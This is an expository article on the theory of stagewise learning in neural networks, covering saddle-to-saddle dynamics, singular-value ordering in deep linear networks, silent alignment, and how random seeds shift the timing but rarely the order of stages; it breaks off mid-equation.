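# Why Neural Networks Can Learn in the Same Order on Every Run: The Theory

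## What learning stages are, and what it means for their order to repeat

Neural networks often learn in stages. The network's error barely changes for a long stretch of training, drops quickly as the network learns an identifiable part of its task, then levels off until the next drop. Researchers who repeat the training from a different random start often see the stages come in the same order. For example, two runs on the same data might both begin with an error of 12. In one, the error falls to 5 around step 1,100, to 2 around step 1,700 and to nearly 0 around step 2,800. In the other, it falls to the same levels at different times, around steps 1,200, 1,600 and 3,000. The neurons involved probably differ too, so neuron 40 in one run may do what neuron 12 does in the other.

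These two curves are invented, but trained networks show the same pattern. In *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), 100 copies of an image classifier learned their classes in a common order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that different language models learn skills at different times but in a fairly consistent order.

The error in such a curve is the loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones (here, the squared differences added up). It depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one neuron acts on the next. At each step, gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change of the weights lowers the loss fastest, and moves them a little that way. In practice it estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples, which makes it stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most of the theory works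 with gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights $\theta$ follow a smooth path:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Gradient flow has no randomness in it. Once the starting weights are there, so is the whole path.

Randomness enters a real run through its seed, the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) separates a model seed, which sets the starting weights, from a data seed, which sets the make-up and order of the batches. Image training often adds a third source, random alterations of the pictures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that every repetition produces the same network if all of these are held fixed. When all of them were changed, pairs of networks in that study disagreed on about 8.5% of their predictions. The puzzle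 is why changing the seed affects the resulting network but often has so little effect on the order of the stages.

### Plateaus and saddles

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes. The usual explanation is that the run is passing close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so gradient descent takes tiny steps.

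Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduced part of a network to two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, whose product should match a target $s$. With $s = 1$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. At $a = b = 0$, the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. Moving to $a = b = 0.1$ lowers the loss to 0.49, and moving to $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$ raises it to 0.51. The loss surface curves downward along the diagonal $a = b$, and this negative curvature makes the origin a strict saddle. The push away from the origin is proportional to a run's distance from it, so that distance grows exponentially.

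A degenerate saddle lacks that curvature. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) calls such saddles "non-strict" and gives a sum of cubes as an example, such as $x^3 + y^3$ at the origin. The loss falls when $x$ or $y$ goes negative, but the curvature at the origin is zero in every direction, and the push grows only with the square of the distance. At $x = -0.01$, the push on $x$ is 0.0003. In the strict example, with both weights at 0.01, the push on each weight is about 0.01, some thirty times larger.

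The difference shows up in training. Achour and colleagues fitted a five-layer linear network to random data with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Runs left the strict saddles quickly, but near the degenerate ones they typically stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the data). Someone watching only the loss could easily have thought training had finished.

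The weights can also change while the loss is flat. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) shows that when the starting weights are small, they first turn toward the right directions while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss falls only later. This early phase is called silent alignment.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, proposed that a run with very small starting weights passes close to a whole sequence of saddles, with a plateau at each. They proved a version of the first leg, from the origin to the next saddle, and conjectured the rest. The size of the starting weights matters a great deal here:

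- In the small-initialization regime, the weights start so small that the network's output is near zero and it has to learn its features.
- In the lazy regime, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, analysed, the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a fixed linear model of its parameters.

Jacot and colleagues found that wide linear networks with small initial weights start close to a saddle of the loss and far from any minimum, while those with large initial weights start close to a minimum and far from any saddle. The saddle-to-saddle picture therefore applies mostly to small initializations.

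### What a network acquires at each stage

To say that two runs learned the same things in the same order, we need a list of those things. We can get one from linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix acting on the input. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the idea with living things and their properties. The table below is a slightly enlarged version of the paper's, with a 1 where the item has the property.

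| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has one input neuron per item. Given an item, it should output that item's column in the table of items and properties. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any such table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode combines one set of item scores with one set of property scores, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for.

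In this table, the strongest mode gives all four items the same score and captures the average of each property: everything grows, half the items move, and a quarter fly. Its singular value is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65. The second mode separates animals from plants and has singular value $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. The last two modes separate canary from salmon and oak from rose, respectively, and both have singular value 1.

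Adding the modes one at a time gives the outputs of a half-trained network. With the first mode alone, "salmon moves" and "oak moves" are both 0.5. The animal–plant mode corrects them to 1 and 0. It also raises "salmon flies" from 0.25 to 0.5, because only animals fly in the table. This answer therefore gets worse before the canary–salmon mode lowers it to 0.

The invented curves at the start come from this table. A network that outputs only zeros has a squared-error loss of 12, one for each 1 in the table. Learning each mode lowers the loss by the square of its singular value, which is 7 for the first mode, 3 for the second, and 1 for each of the last two. The loss therefore falls from 12 to 5, then to 2, and then to 0 as the network learns the two tied modes at about the same time.

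Most data do not come as a neat table, so the theory uses the input-output correlation matrix. If $x$ is the vector of inputs and $y$ the vector of desired outputs, this is the average of their product over the training examples:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x^{T}\right]$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of output $i$ times input $j$. If each item appears equally often, the matrix for the example is the table divided by four. The modes stay the same, and the singular values become about 0.66, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.25. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, and the weights start small, modes with larger singular values are learned earlier, according to a formula that Saxe and colleagues derived.

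Nonlinear networks have no ready-made list like this, so researchers have to choose what to count. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) count the hidden units that a network effectively uses, while studies of language models tend to count skills. Whether an order "repeats" depends partly on this choice, because the order of a coarse enough list will repeat almost anywhere.

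### Order, timing and neurons

"The stages repeat" can mean that the network learns the parts in the same order, that it learns each part at the same training time, or that the same neurons carry each part. In the opening picture, the order repeats but the times and neurons differ. The other combinations are also possible, and some are easy to construct.

If we take the starting weights of a finished run, shuffle the hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections, and train again on the same batches, the loss is the same at every step. The order and timing of learning are also the same, but each job moves to a different position in the layer. In linear networks, we can also rotate a hidden layer, which blends its neurons. Jacot and colleagues show that gradient flow then follows the rotated path and the outputs stay the same. The question of which neuron encodes the fact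 that canaries fly may therefore have no answer that holds from run to run, or even a clear answer within one run.

Two runs can reach their learning stages at the same steps but learn the features in a different order. Suppose a task has two features, A and B, with exactly interchangeable roles in the data, and a network learns A at step 1,000 and B at step 2,000. (Zhang and colleagues found separate plateaus like this, even with equally strong features, in linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models.) If we swap A and B throughout the starting weights and the sequence of training examples, the new run learns B at step 1,000 and A at step 2,000, and the neuron that carried A now carries B. The two runs have identical loss curves, so matching curves are weaker evidence of a shared order than they may seem.

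Finally, the same neurons can carry the same features on every run even when the order and timing of learning change. This happens if one hidden neuron connects only to A's input and output, and another only to B's, because the wiring then determines which neuron carries which feature. If A and B are equally strong in the data, the feature whose neuron happens to start with larger weights is learned first, so both order and timing vary with the seed.

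Theories of stage order mostly concern the sequence, and several of them leave room for the seed to affect other aspects of training. Two papers offer some direct support for this in the case of the data seed. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on noisy batches still learns its modes from strongest to weakest, and the noise mainly changes how long each transition takes. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that small language models go through the same sequence of broad phases even when their training data is deliberately ordered differently.

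### Three possible causes of a fixed order

One possibility is a race, in which all the features grow from the beginning at different speeds and the loss drops whenever one becomes large enough to affect it. The modes of the table behave like this. Learning to tell a canary from a salmon does not depend on having learned that animals move, but it takes longer because its singular value is smaller. If we removed the animal–plant mode from the data, the network would learn the canary–salmon mode at the same time as before, at least in the idealized case where modes do not interact.

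A race produces a repeatable order only if the data determine the speeds. In the quadratic networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, where a hidden unit's response depends on the square of its incoming weights, the early race is between units. Their starting weights largely determine which one pulls ahead, so the winner changes with the random seed.

Alternatively, a later feature may need an earlier one. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) studies targets that depend on only a few of $d$ input coordinates, and describes SGD as finding these coordinates in batches, each building on those it already has. Let the inputs be $+1$ or $-1$ and the target be

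$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

Once a network has found $z_1$, it needs only one new coordinate to learn the next term, and the same is true of each term after that. If the target is the last product alone, the network has to find all four coordinates at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the paper estimates that the number of steps grows like $d$ with the earlier terms and like $d^3$ without them. For $d = 100$, that is a hundred versus a million. The general claim is a conjecture, though the paper proves a version of it for fully connected networks. Here, removing the early features greatly delays the late one, so in principle an experimenter could remove early features to test whether a late one depends on them or is just learned more slowly.

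The last candidate is a trade-off between fit and complexity, and speed plays no part in it. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and updates it as examples come in. By a formula of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, the cost of a region of weight space after $n$ examples is roughly

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per example there and $\lambda$ measures complexity. (It is lower where more changes of the weights leave the loss unaffected.) The learner favours the region with the lowest cost. Say that a complex solution beats a simple one by 0.01 in $\ell$ but is worse by 1 in $\lambda$. Up to about 650 examples the simple solution costs less, and beyond that the complex one does. The simple one comes first even for a learner that could jump to any solution instantly.

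*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a small language model and used the points where it levelled off to divide training into stages. The model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, then a circuit for continuing repeated sequences, and runs with other seeds had similar stages. But Watanabe's formula describes what a Bayesian learner does as the number of examples grows, whereas SGD moves one set of weights along a path. Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection between the two as an analogy that motivates their method, and say the general link is not yet understood.

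## How singular values set the order in deep linear networks

The race between features is easiest to follow in a linear network with two layers of weights, which Saxe and colleagues solved exactly. The network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the activity of the hidden neurons, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the output. A single matrix could compute the same outputs. Training is different with two, though, because each layer's effect depends on the other. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

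$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right)W_1^{T}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the input-output correlation matrix, and $\Sigma^{x}$ is the input correlation matrix. The term in brackets is the remaining error, and each layer changes in proportion to this error times the other layer's weights. When both layers' weights are close to zero, both layers change very slowly, which produces the first plateau.

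### From matrices to a single mode

Saxe and colleagues needed three assumptions to reduce these equations to one for a single mode.

They first assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally strong, so that $\Sigma^{x}$ is the identity matrix. The data then enter the equations only through $\Sigma^{yx}$, and its singular value decomposition splits the problem into modes. Each mode has one set of weights from its input pattern to the hidden neurons and another from the hidden neurons to its output pattern.

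The modes can still interfere. If two of them use the same hidden neurons, the signal for "canary or salmon" leaks into the output for "animal or plant", and gradient descent has to remove the leak. The second assumption is that the weights start aligned with the modes: the two sets of weights for a mode point in the same direction among the hidden neurons, and different modes have perpendicular directions. Then there is no leak at the start and none develops later. These aligned settings form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. Only the size of each set can change, so a mode with singular value $s$ needs just two numbers, $a$ for its incoming weights and $b$ for its outgoing ones:

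$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

The third assumption is that the layers are balanced, with $a = b$. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so layers that start equal stay equal. Layers that start with small, unequal weights become nearly balanced as the weights grow. If $a$ starts at $2\times10^{-6}$ and $b$ at $10^{-6}$, their squares always differ by $3\times10^{-12}$. That difference is large relative to the starting squares but negligible once both weights are near 1.

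Let $w = ab$ be the strength of the mode in the network's output. By the product rule, $dw/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-w)$, and with $a=b$ this becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(s-w).$$

While $w$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$. As it approaches $s$, the growth stops. The solution is a logistic curve,

$$w(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(s/w_0-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

where $w_0$ is the starting strength. Setting $w = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half-learned the mode:

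$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left(s/w_0-1\right)}{2s}.$$

The singular value $s$ appears twice in this formula, but the one in the denominator matters far more than the one inside the logarithm, so doubling $s$ roughly halves the time.

### An example with three modes

Suppose the target has singular values 3, 2 and 1, and every $a$ and $b$ starts at $10^{-6}$, so $w_0 = 10^{-12}$. The squared error starts at $9+4+1 = 14$.

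| Singular value | Half-learned at | Time from 10% to 90% | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

At time 4.8, when the first mode is half-learned, the second has grown from $10^{-12}$ to about $0.0002$, and the third to about $10^{-8}$. Neither is large enough to visibly affect the loss.

Starting weights of $10^{-3}$ would bring the half-times down to about 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. The order is the same and the waits are about half as long, but each rise from 10% to 90% takes as long as before. With $w_0 = 0.1$, the half-times are about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1, so the rises overlap and the loss falls in one smooth sweep. Small weights therefore make the stages visible by stretching the gaps between them. (Since $w_0$ sits inside a logarithm, moderate differences between seeds mostly shift the times.)

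The ordering also depends on the second layer. In a single-layer network trained on the same data, each mode follows $dw/dt = s - w$, which gives $w = s(1-e^{-t})$ from a start at zero. Every mode then reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$, whatever its singular value, because a stronger mode grows faster but has proportionally further to go. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) also found that one layer learns the components simultaneously, while two layers learn them in sequence. With two layers, a mode's growth is proportional to its current size, so a small difference in rate can become a very large difference in strength.

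Real training does not start on the invariant manifold, so Saxe and colleagues compared their logistic curves with simulations that started from small random weights. The data had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features. The curves were a reasonable approximation for both the linear network and one with a nonlinear hidden layer, although the nonlinearity and competition between modes delayed learning. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the fit for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

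### How random weights become aligned

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) uses silent alignment, a term it introduced, to explain why a solution for carefully aligned weights can also work for random ones.

The simplest case has one output and whitened inputs, with a target of strength $s$ that depends on the input along a single direction $\beta$. For one hidden neuron, let $a$ be its outgoing weight and $c$ the part of its incoming weights that points along $\beta$. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the error is almost the whole target. The equations for this neuron are then linear:

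$$\frac{da}{dt} = s\,c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = s\,a.$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that $a+c$ grows like $e^{st}$ while $a-c$ shrinks like $e^{-st}$. The neuron's other incoming weights barely change, because they receive almost no gradient from the error.

Take $s = 1$ and measure the weights in millionths. Suppose a neuron starts with $a = 2$, $c = -1$, and an incoming weight of 1 in some irrelevant direction. At $t = 5$, $a$ and $c$ are both about 74, and the irrelevant weight is still about 1. The incoming weights now point almost exactly along $\beta$ and match the outgoing weight in size, so the neuron satisfies the alignment and balance assumptions. If it is the only hidden neuron, the network's output along $\beta$ is only about $5\times10^{-9}$ of its target, and the loss has fallen by about one part in a hundred million. The output doesn't reach half its target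 until around $t = 14.5$.

After that, the weights mostly grow in scale, and a conservation law keeps the layers matched. For whole weight matrices, the analogue of $a^2-b^2$ is a matrix that measures the imbalance between the layers. This matrix starts tiny and gradient flow keeps it constant, so the imbalance stays tiny.

Alignment takes a time of about $1/s$ however small the starting weights are, because shrinking them all by a factor of ten shrinks $a$ and $c$ equally and leaves their directions unchanged. But the time until the loss falls grows with the logarithm of $1/w_0$, so smaller starting weights give alignment more time to finish before the loss falls.

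When there are several modes, Atanasov and colleagues require even the weakest to align before the network starts learning the strongest. The example above meets this condition because the mode with $s = 1$ aligns over a time of about 1, and the network doesn't learn half of the mode with $s = 3$ until 4.8. If we start the weights at 0.1 instead, the strongest mode's half-time falls to about 0.95, so alignment and learning overlap. Modes that share hidden neurons also compete, which pushes their directions apart.

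Martin and colleagues reached a similar picture from an exact solution, starting with one layer at zero and the other random, with perpendicular columns of equal length. In the limit of a very small starting scale $\rho$, their network has learned every singular value above $1/(2q)$ by time $q\ln(1/\rho)$, provided that its hidden layer is wide enough. This agrees with the half-time formula. (With very many modes, the separate steps merge into a continuous process.)

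Atanasov and colleagues also looked for silent alignment in nonlinear networks. They trained one on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, and tracked how strongly a training step on each image would affect the outputs for the others. This pattern of influence, the network's tangent kernel, aligned with the correct labels by around time 50, before the loss began to change at around 300.

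If the inputs are not whitened and some vary more than others, the weights first turn toward $\Sigma^{x}\beta$ instead of $\beta$. For example, suppose the target depends on two inputs in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8, and the first input has four times the variance of the second. The weights first turn toward proportions of about 0.95 and 0.32, then have to turn back toward 0.6 and 0.8 while the loss is falling. The alignment is then no longer silent, and turning and growing are no longer cleanly separated. In a nonlinear network trained on natural images, Atanasov and colleagues found that the alignment settled sooner the closer the data were to whitened.

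### Accuracy can change before the loss

While the loss stays flat, the network's answers can change as well as its weights. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answers depend on how the scores compare, even when they are all tiny. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found in *The Accuracy Well* that networks with very small starting weights can quickly become accurate, then get worse, and recover only much later. The loss doesn't visibly change during the first rise in accuracy, and accuracy is usually lowest around when the loss starts to fall.

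For two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs, they traced this to the singular values. With small random starting weights, the average strength of mode $j$ early in training is proportional to

$$\sinh(2s_jt) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2s_jt}-e^{-2s_jt}\right).$$

With singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the strengths at $t = 0.05$ are in the ratio 3.04 to 2.01 to 1, almost exactly as in the target. If the network is wide enough, the random part of its output is relatively small, so the output is a scaled-down copy of the whole target and gives the same classes. At $t = 2$ the ratio is about 2,980 to 55 to 1. The strongest mode now determines nearly every answer, and any distinctions that depended on the weaker modes disappear until those modes grow to full size.

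The accuracy falls only if the strongest mode alone classifies worse than the full target. An extreme case is a network that learns a random function from $p$ inputs to $p$ possible outputs. If $n$ inputs share an output, its mode has singular value $\sqrt{n}$, so the network learns the modes of more common outputs faster. For an input with a less common output, random fluctuations amplified by the fast modes can outgrow the correct score. Gusev and colleagues proved that, in the limit of a large problem and network with a sufficiently wide hidden layer, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to 0, then returns to 100%. If every input has its own output, all the singular values are equal, and a two-layer network shows no drop.

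The proofs apply to linear networks, but similar wells appeared in experiments with nonlinear networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. The digit result repeated across five seeds.

This makes stages harder to count. A researcher tracking accuracy would see it rise and fall during a single plateau in the loss. During the rise, the network gets answers right that depend on both strong and weak modes, so the modes would not seem to be learned in order of singular value. But that order describes when each mode's strength becomes comparable to its strength in the target. To test it, we have to measure the strengths of the modes or the drops in loss they cause, using the same measure in every run.

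### Why broad categories come first

We now apply the half-time formula to the earlier table of living things, summing the errors over the four items and again starting with $w_0 = 10^{-12}$. The half-times are about 5.4 for the mode that all four items share, 8.1 for animals versus plants, and 13.8 for the two finer distinctions.

In their work on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues showed that this pattern holds generally for data with a certain tree structure. They imagined each property passing down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing on every branch, so items that separated recently share more properties.

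A small tree is enough to see why this favours broad distinctions. Let the trunk split into animals and plants, and each of these into two items. A property starts as $+1$ or $-1$ and flips with probability 0.1 on each branch, so the correlation between two items is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for every branch between them. It is 0.64 for canary and salmon, which are two branches apart, and 0.41 for canary and oak, which are four apart. With many properties, the squared singular values are proportional to:

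- $1 + 0.64 + 2(0.41) = 2.46$ for what all four items share
- $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.41) = 0.82$ for animals versus plants
- $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ for canary versus salmon, and the same for oak versus rose

Taking square roots makes the animal–plant mode about 1.5 times as strong as the finer ones, so the network learns it in about two-thirds of the time. The mode is stronger because the canary and salmon share most of the properties that set them apart from plants. In earlier simulations, a nonlinear network trained on a larger set of living things also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

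But the learning order depends on the singular values, not on breadth itself. If canary and salmon had a correlation of $-0.5$, as did oak and rose, and animals and plants were uncorrelated, the squared singular values would be proportional to 1.5 for the fine distinctions and 0.5 for the broad one, so the network would learn the fine distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues made a similar argument for middle-level categories such as "bird", which gain an advantage over "animal" when the data make those categories unusually different from one another.

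A category can also be too weak to have a stage at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a group of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, hidden in a noisy table of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. The network can learn the group only if

$$\text{SNR}\times\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1,$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the group than outside it. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties with an SNR of 1, a group of 40 items with 40 shared properties scores about 1.26 and is learnable. A group of 30 with 30 scores about 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

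### Greedy low-rank learning

The same ordering appears in matrix factorization, which recovers an unknown matrix by writing it as a product of two others. A matrix's rank is the number of modes it contains. If the training data include the whole matrix, the problem is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network on whitened inputs.

Gidel and colleagues proved that, in the limit of starting weights going to zero, the network moves through the best solution of rank one, then the best of rank two, and so on. In the three-mode example, the rank-one and rank-two solutions have squared errors of 5 and 1. If time is measured in units that grow with the logarithm of the inverse starting size, each mode switches on abruptly at time $1/s$. They proved this for both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps.

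Their version also relaxes the whitening assumption. The input variance may differ between directions, as long as the modes of $\Sigma^{yx}$ line up at least approximately with the directions in which the inputs vary. If $\lambda$ is the input variance along a mode, the mode's final strength is $s/\lambda$, but $s$ still sets when it appears. A mode with $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 4$ therefore appears before one with $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, even though its final strength is 0.5 and the other's is 1. Ranking these modes by their final strength would give the wrong order.

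Clean separation between modes can require extremely small starting weights. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) shows that the starting size has to be exponentially small for two layers, but only polynomially small for deeper models. For example, in a two-layer network with singular values of 1.1 and 1, the half-time formula gives a gap between half-times equal to the weaker mode's 10%-to-90% rise time only when the starting weights are around $2\times10^{-11}$. With weights of $10^{-3}$, the two rises overlap almost completely.

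When training uses only some entries of the matrix, the full set of modes is not available to determine the order. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports that the learned matrix still develops a few large singular values and many small ones, and that its singular directions line up with those of the gradient. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains how this keeps the rank low. A singular value grows faster the larger it already is and the more its direction would reduce the loss. When the singular values start near zero, they grow slowly at first, then rapidly, one after another.

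Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turned this into an explicit procedure called greedy low-rank learning. It starts from zero, adds a tiny rank-one piece in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent until progress stops at that rank. If the solution is still not optimal, it raises the rank by one, adding another tiny piece in the direction that now lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent again. Li and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows the same path.

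If the whole matrix is visible, the error left after each phase consists of the missing modes, so the procedure fits them in order of singular value. If some entries are missing, the best next direction depends on what the earlier phases have fitted, and it need not match any mode of the true matrix. The data still determine the order as long as one direction is strictly best at every step. But the stages are no longer independent, so changing an early one can change which feature the network learns next.

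## Why the order can hold while the timing shifts between seeds

The examples so far started every mode at the same size. In a real run, the seed starts each mode at a slightly different size, so a weak mode can start out larger than a strong one. Whether the weak mode can then be learned first depends on how its initial advantage compares with the difference in growth rates, and we can calculate both close to a strict saddle.

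### How long it takes to escape a saddle

Let $u$ be the displacement of the weights from the saddle. While it is small, the gradient is a linear function of it, and gradient flow reduces to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -Hu,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the saddle. A displacement along a direction with curvature $-s$ grows like $e^{st}$, and one along a direction with positive curvature dies away. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, the growing direction at the origin is $a=b$, and its growth rate is the singular value $s$, half that of the mode's strength $ab$.

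Suppose the seed puts the run at a distance $\varepsilon|Z|$ from the saddle along this direction, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the starting weights and $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If we say that the run escapes once its displacement reaches 1, the escape time $T$ satisfies $\varepsilon|Z|e^{sT}=1$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon) - \ln|Z|}{s}.$$

The seed affects only the term $-\ln|Z|/s$. On average this term adds $0.64/s$, with a standard deviation of about $1.11/s$, and neither number depends on $\varepsilon$. A run that starts twice as far out as another escapes $0.69/s$ earlier, however small the two distances are, because both distances grow by the same factor in the same time. The wait that all seeds share, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/s$, keeps growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

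Here are the escape times for growth rates of 3, 2 and 1 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$:

| Growth rate | Mean escape time | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.37 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.56 | 6.7 to 7.9 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 1.11 | 13.3 to 15.9 |

These ranges don't overlap, but the spread is lopsided. A draw of $|Z|$ above 3 and a draw below 0.003 are about equally rare, at roughly one seed in 400. With $s=1$, a draw of 3 brings the escape forward by 1.1, while a draw of 0.003 delays it by 5.8. (In a wide hidden layer, many neurons contribute to each mode and their draws average out, so the spread is smaller.)

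The spread for a single draw is about 8% of the total wait at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and 4% at $10^{-12}$. Because this share shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does, the modes switch on at fixed times in the limit that Gidel and colleagues studied.

The same law holds when the randomness comes during the run. In *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*, Bakhtin considered a system that starts at a saddle, or on a path leading into it, and receives small random kicks of size $\varepsilon$ throughout. He proved that the escape time minus $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the fastest growth rate, converges to a random quantity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. That quantity is $-\ln|N|/\lambda$, with $N$ a normal draw, plus a fixed travel time to the exit.

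Early kicks matter most because they have the most time to grow. For a run that starts exactly at the saddle, the kicks before time $1/\lambda$ contribute about 86% of the variance of $N$. Small persistent noise therefore acts much like a random starting position.

### When the stronger feature comes first

Take two features with growth rates $s_1 > s_2$ and independent draws $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The stronger feature escapes first if

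$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)-\ln|Z_1|}{s_1} < \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)-\ln|Z_2|}{s_2},$$

which rearranges to

$$s_1\ln|Z_2| - s_2\ln|Z_1| < (s_1-s_2)\ln(1/\varepsilon).$$

The left side depends on the seed but not on $\varepsilon$, while the right side is the same for every seed and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So for any fixed gap in strength, the probability that the stronger feature comes first tends to 1. If the gap is small, though, $\varepsilon$ may have to be extremely small before that probability gets close to 1.

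For growth rates of 3 and 2, the numbers are:

| Starting size $\varepsilon$ | Mean gap between escapes | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the weaker comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.3 | 0.67 | about 2% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.4 | 0.67 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 4.7 | 0.67 | about 1 in 1.5 million |

The last column comes from the ordering condition. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the weaker feature comes first only if $|Z_1| < 0.001\,|Z_2|^{1.5}$. If $|Z_1| = 1$, this requires $|Z_2| > 100$, which practically never happens with a normal draw. If $|Z_2| = 1$, it requires $|Z_1| < 0.001$, which happens for about one seed in 1,250. A swap is therefore almost always due to an unusually small start for the strong feature.

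Bakhtin and Chen (2019), in *Atypical exit events near a repelling equilibrium*, found the same pattern in systems with small persistent noise. When there are two growing directions, the chance of leaving along the slower one is about

$$c\,\varepsilon^{\,s_1/s_2-1}$$

for some constant $c$. In their two-dimensional example, the slower direction behaves fairly normally on these rare runs, while the faster one stays small for an abnormally long time.

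In the three-mode example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the exponent shows which pairs of modes could swap. For the modes with rates 3 and 2, the exponent is 0.5, and they swap on about one seed in 1,500. For rates 2 and 1 it is 1, and the chance is just under one in a million. For rates 3 and 1 it is 2, and the chance is around one in a trillion. If someone trained 20 of these networks, there would be about a 99% chance that all of them learned the modes in the same order. Modes with nearly equal rates would swap far more often.

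All this assumes that each feature keeps its growth rate until it escapes. When features interact, learning one can change how fast the others grow, so the linear equation around one saddle predicts only which feature escapes first.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended the race to two-layer networks where this happens. They divide the hidden neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero. Each dormant neuron has a utility $U$, which measures how well its output, for weights scaled to length 1, correlates with the remaining error. Near a strict saddle, the length $r$ of its actual weights follows

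$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 2Ur,$$

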